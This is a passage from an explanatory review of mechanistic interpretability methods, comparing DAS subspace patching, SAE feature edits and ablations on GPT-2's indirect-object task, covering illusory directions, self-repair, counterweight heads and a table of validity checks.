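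That last concern matters little here, because the average logit difference was about 3.3, so a 46.7% fall is roughly 1.5 logits. Makelov and colleagues also note that four heads normally supply the position signal, so one part of the model could matter without changing the answer by itself.

The criticism is stronger for the factual-recall experiment, because the researchers fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only make the model return the donor's answer, and would probably not work for other facts. The IOI direction doesn't have this problem, because its test prompts used a new sentence template and new names, objects and places.

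A more charitable reading of the MLP result is that the MLP contains two subspaces that do carry the position of the names but cancel each other out, and the patch separates them. The last two rows of the two-number table show such a pair, with effects of −1 and 1. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely. They argue that almost any MLP between two parts that communicate through the residual stream will contain a direction like the patched one, whatever its weights, and that it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task and cancelled themselves out.

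Both sides also have to decide what counts as a natural unit. In the three-value network, rotating the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the direct route without changing the computation. Makelov and colleagues concede this, but defend their reading of GPT-2 by arguing that attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work, so one shouldn't mix their activations freely.

The two teams disagree less about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the best residual-stream direction changed the answer on about 70% of prompts and the best MLP direction on about 4%. They conclude that the MLP activations contain hardly any information about the names' position. So neither team would use the 46.7% result to argue that this MLP normally tracks the order of the names.

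### How exposed are SAE features?

DAS searches for directions that change the output, so it will find a dormant route if that route works well. An SAE only learns to reconstruct activations. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) argues similarly for its own subspaces, which are chosen to be as independent of each other as possible. In the two-number example, the diagonal direction and the direction perpendicular to it both depend entirely on the first number, so a method that seeks independent subspaces would avoid that split.

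SAE training offers some protection too. A feature along (1, 1) would reconstruct (1, 0) badly, because it would make the second number nonzero. But two overlapping features can cancel each other's errors. In the earlier example, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with activation 5, add up to (8, 0). Suppose the donor is (0, 0), with neither feature active, and the output is again the second number. Copying both features from the donor leaves the output at 0, as full replacement does, but copying only the first changes it to −3.

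The standard SAE objective can encourage this kind of overlap. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that when a concept takes up several dimensions, extra directions within that space score better under this objective than a minimal set does. Delisle and Tan's cancelling features are a real example of overlap, although their experiments don't show whether editing them activates a dormant route.

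Choosing features for their effect on the output can bring back the problem that SAE training avoids, though choosing a few from a fixed list gives much less freedom than DAS has. An experimenter who wants a negative output would pick the first feature and leave out the second, which pushes the other way. The greedy search for the closest activation would change both if allowed two changes. Zhang and colleagues chose their feature groups by testing edits on development sentences, and Delisle and Tan picked features that favoured the donor's verb. Both teams then used other prompts for the main test.

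Pushing activations outside the model's usual range isn't always a problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention do this, and distinguishes harmless cases from "pernicious" ones, which activate hidden pathways. A pernicious edit can produce exactly the answer the experimenter predicted, and can also change behaviour in ways the test prompts don't reveal. It is unclear how often few-feature edits are pernicious.

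### When a part the model uses seems unnecessary

The opposite error is to conclude that a part is irrelevant because removing it changes little. Suppose the output is the larger of two signals, both equal to 3. Removing one signal leaves the output at 3, even though removing both lowers it to 0. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers similarly make up for most of the effect of knocking out the name movers.

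*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar behaviour during factual recall, where knocking out one attention layer caused another to contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked at individual heads in several models on ordinary training text. Later parts of the model often made up for some of the lost effect, but not all of it, and the amount varied a good deal.

Some of the compensation for a removed head comes from layer normalisation and needs no backup head. Before a module reads the residual stream, layer normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its size. If removing a head shrinks that measure from 10 to 8, every other contribution becomes 25% larger after the division.

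*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers another explanation, which it calls a counterweight. Suppose a name mover adds 4 to the right name's logit and a later head always subtracts half of what the name mover adds. Removing the name mover lowers the logit by only 2, because the later head then has nothing to subtract. This can look as if the model has repaired half of the damage. On IOI, the paper identifies seven heads whose response varies with the size of the edit as it predicts, and all seven are counterweights.

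The distinction matters for explaining the model because a backup head does something new after the edit, while a counterweight was already active before the edit. In both cases, the fall in the output is smaller than the removed head's direct contribution.

Feature ablations can go wrong in the same ways, and feature splitting and absorption can also hide the effect of removing a feature. One remedy is to remove the suspected main parts first, then check whether removing another part has a larger effect than it did with those parts in place. In the example with two signals, removing the second has no effect at first but lowers the output by 3 once the first is gone.

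### Which checks catch which mistakes

No single check covers both kinds of error, and some popular ones would have missed the MLP result.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full replacement at the same site | a part with a much larger effect than the whole | a dormant route whose effect is no larger than the whole's |
| Copying everything except the chosen features | cancellation, or a second copy of the information | redundancy elsewhere in the model |
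| Held-out prompts | features fitted to a few examples | a dormant route that works on every prompt |
| Random directions of the same length | effects of disturbing the model in general | a dormant route found by a targeted search |
| An edit that should change nothing | damage from the SAE's reconstruction | any problem with the chosen features |

A larger effect than full replacement is a reason to examine an edit further, but it doesn't establish whether the edit shows how the model computes. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful to the model, had a larger effect than replacing the whole stream (140.7% against 123.6%). In the three-value network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as full replacement. A larger effect can also have a cause that doesn't make the edit misleading, such as the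 conflict with the new context that Wong and colleagues suggested for full copies in Llama.

Copying only the leftover part, which is everything except the learned direction, helps to interpret such a gap. If effects in the layer 8 MLP simply added up, this would change the logit difference by about −55%, since the two parts together give −8%. A large change away from the donor's answer would suggest that the two parts cancel. If the leftover part instead moved the answer towards the donor's, features other than the chosen ones must matter too.

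Random controls can also test the search. One control applied DAS to an MLP with random weights, and another applied the greedy search on IOI to SAEs with random feature directions. Both are more demanding than comparing the finished edit with a random one, because the same search could also find an edit that works in the random version.

We can't easily tell how reliable these checks are, because nobody has a complete account of a real model's computation to compare them with. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) avoids this problem by giving a real model extra routes that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. An intervention that activates one of these routes is wrong by construction, so the paper can score methods for detecting such interventions.

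### Control and explanation

An edit can be useful even if it works through a route the model doesn't normally use. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for different evidence for claims about controlling a model than for claims about its mechanism. For control, they ask for a comparison with other methods that had the same chance to select features and tune the edit, and for tests of side effects, robustness and whether the change lasts. For a mechanism, they ask for changes in meaning that produce the predicted effects, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other routes that could explain the result.

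An edit can work as intended without showing how the model computes, and the reverse is also possible. Someone who uses ROME to correct a fact needs the new answer to be right, related facts to change with it and other knowledge to stay the same, whether or not the edited layer originally stored the fact. Someone who uses the same edit to find where the model stores facts can't conclude from its success alone that the edited layer stored them. Conversely, an unwanted side effect weakens the claim that a feature edit is precise, but the edit may still have changed the answer by a route the model actually uses.

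The survey counts the agreement circuits found by Marks and colleagues as evidence about mechanism within the tasks they tested, because they used controlled interventions to examine both features and reconstruction errors. For IOI, the evidence for the residual-stream direction goes beyond its effect on the answer. Makelov and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition heads write to it on unedited prompts and that the name movers' attention is sensitive to it. An SAE feature for the order of the names would need the same kind of evidence.
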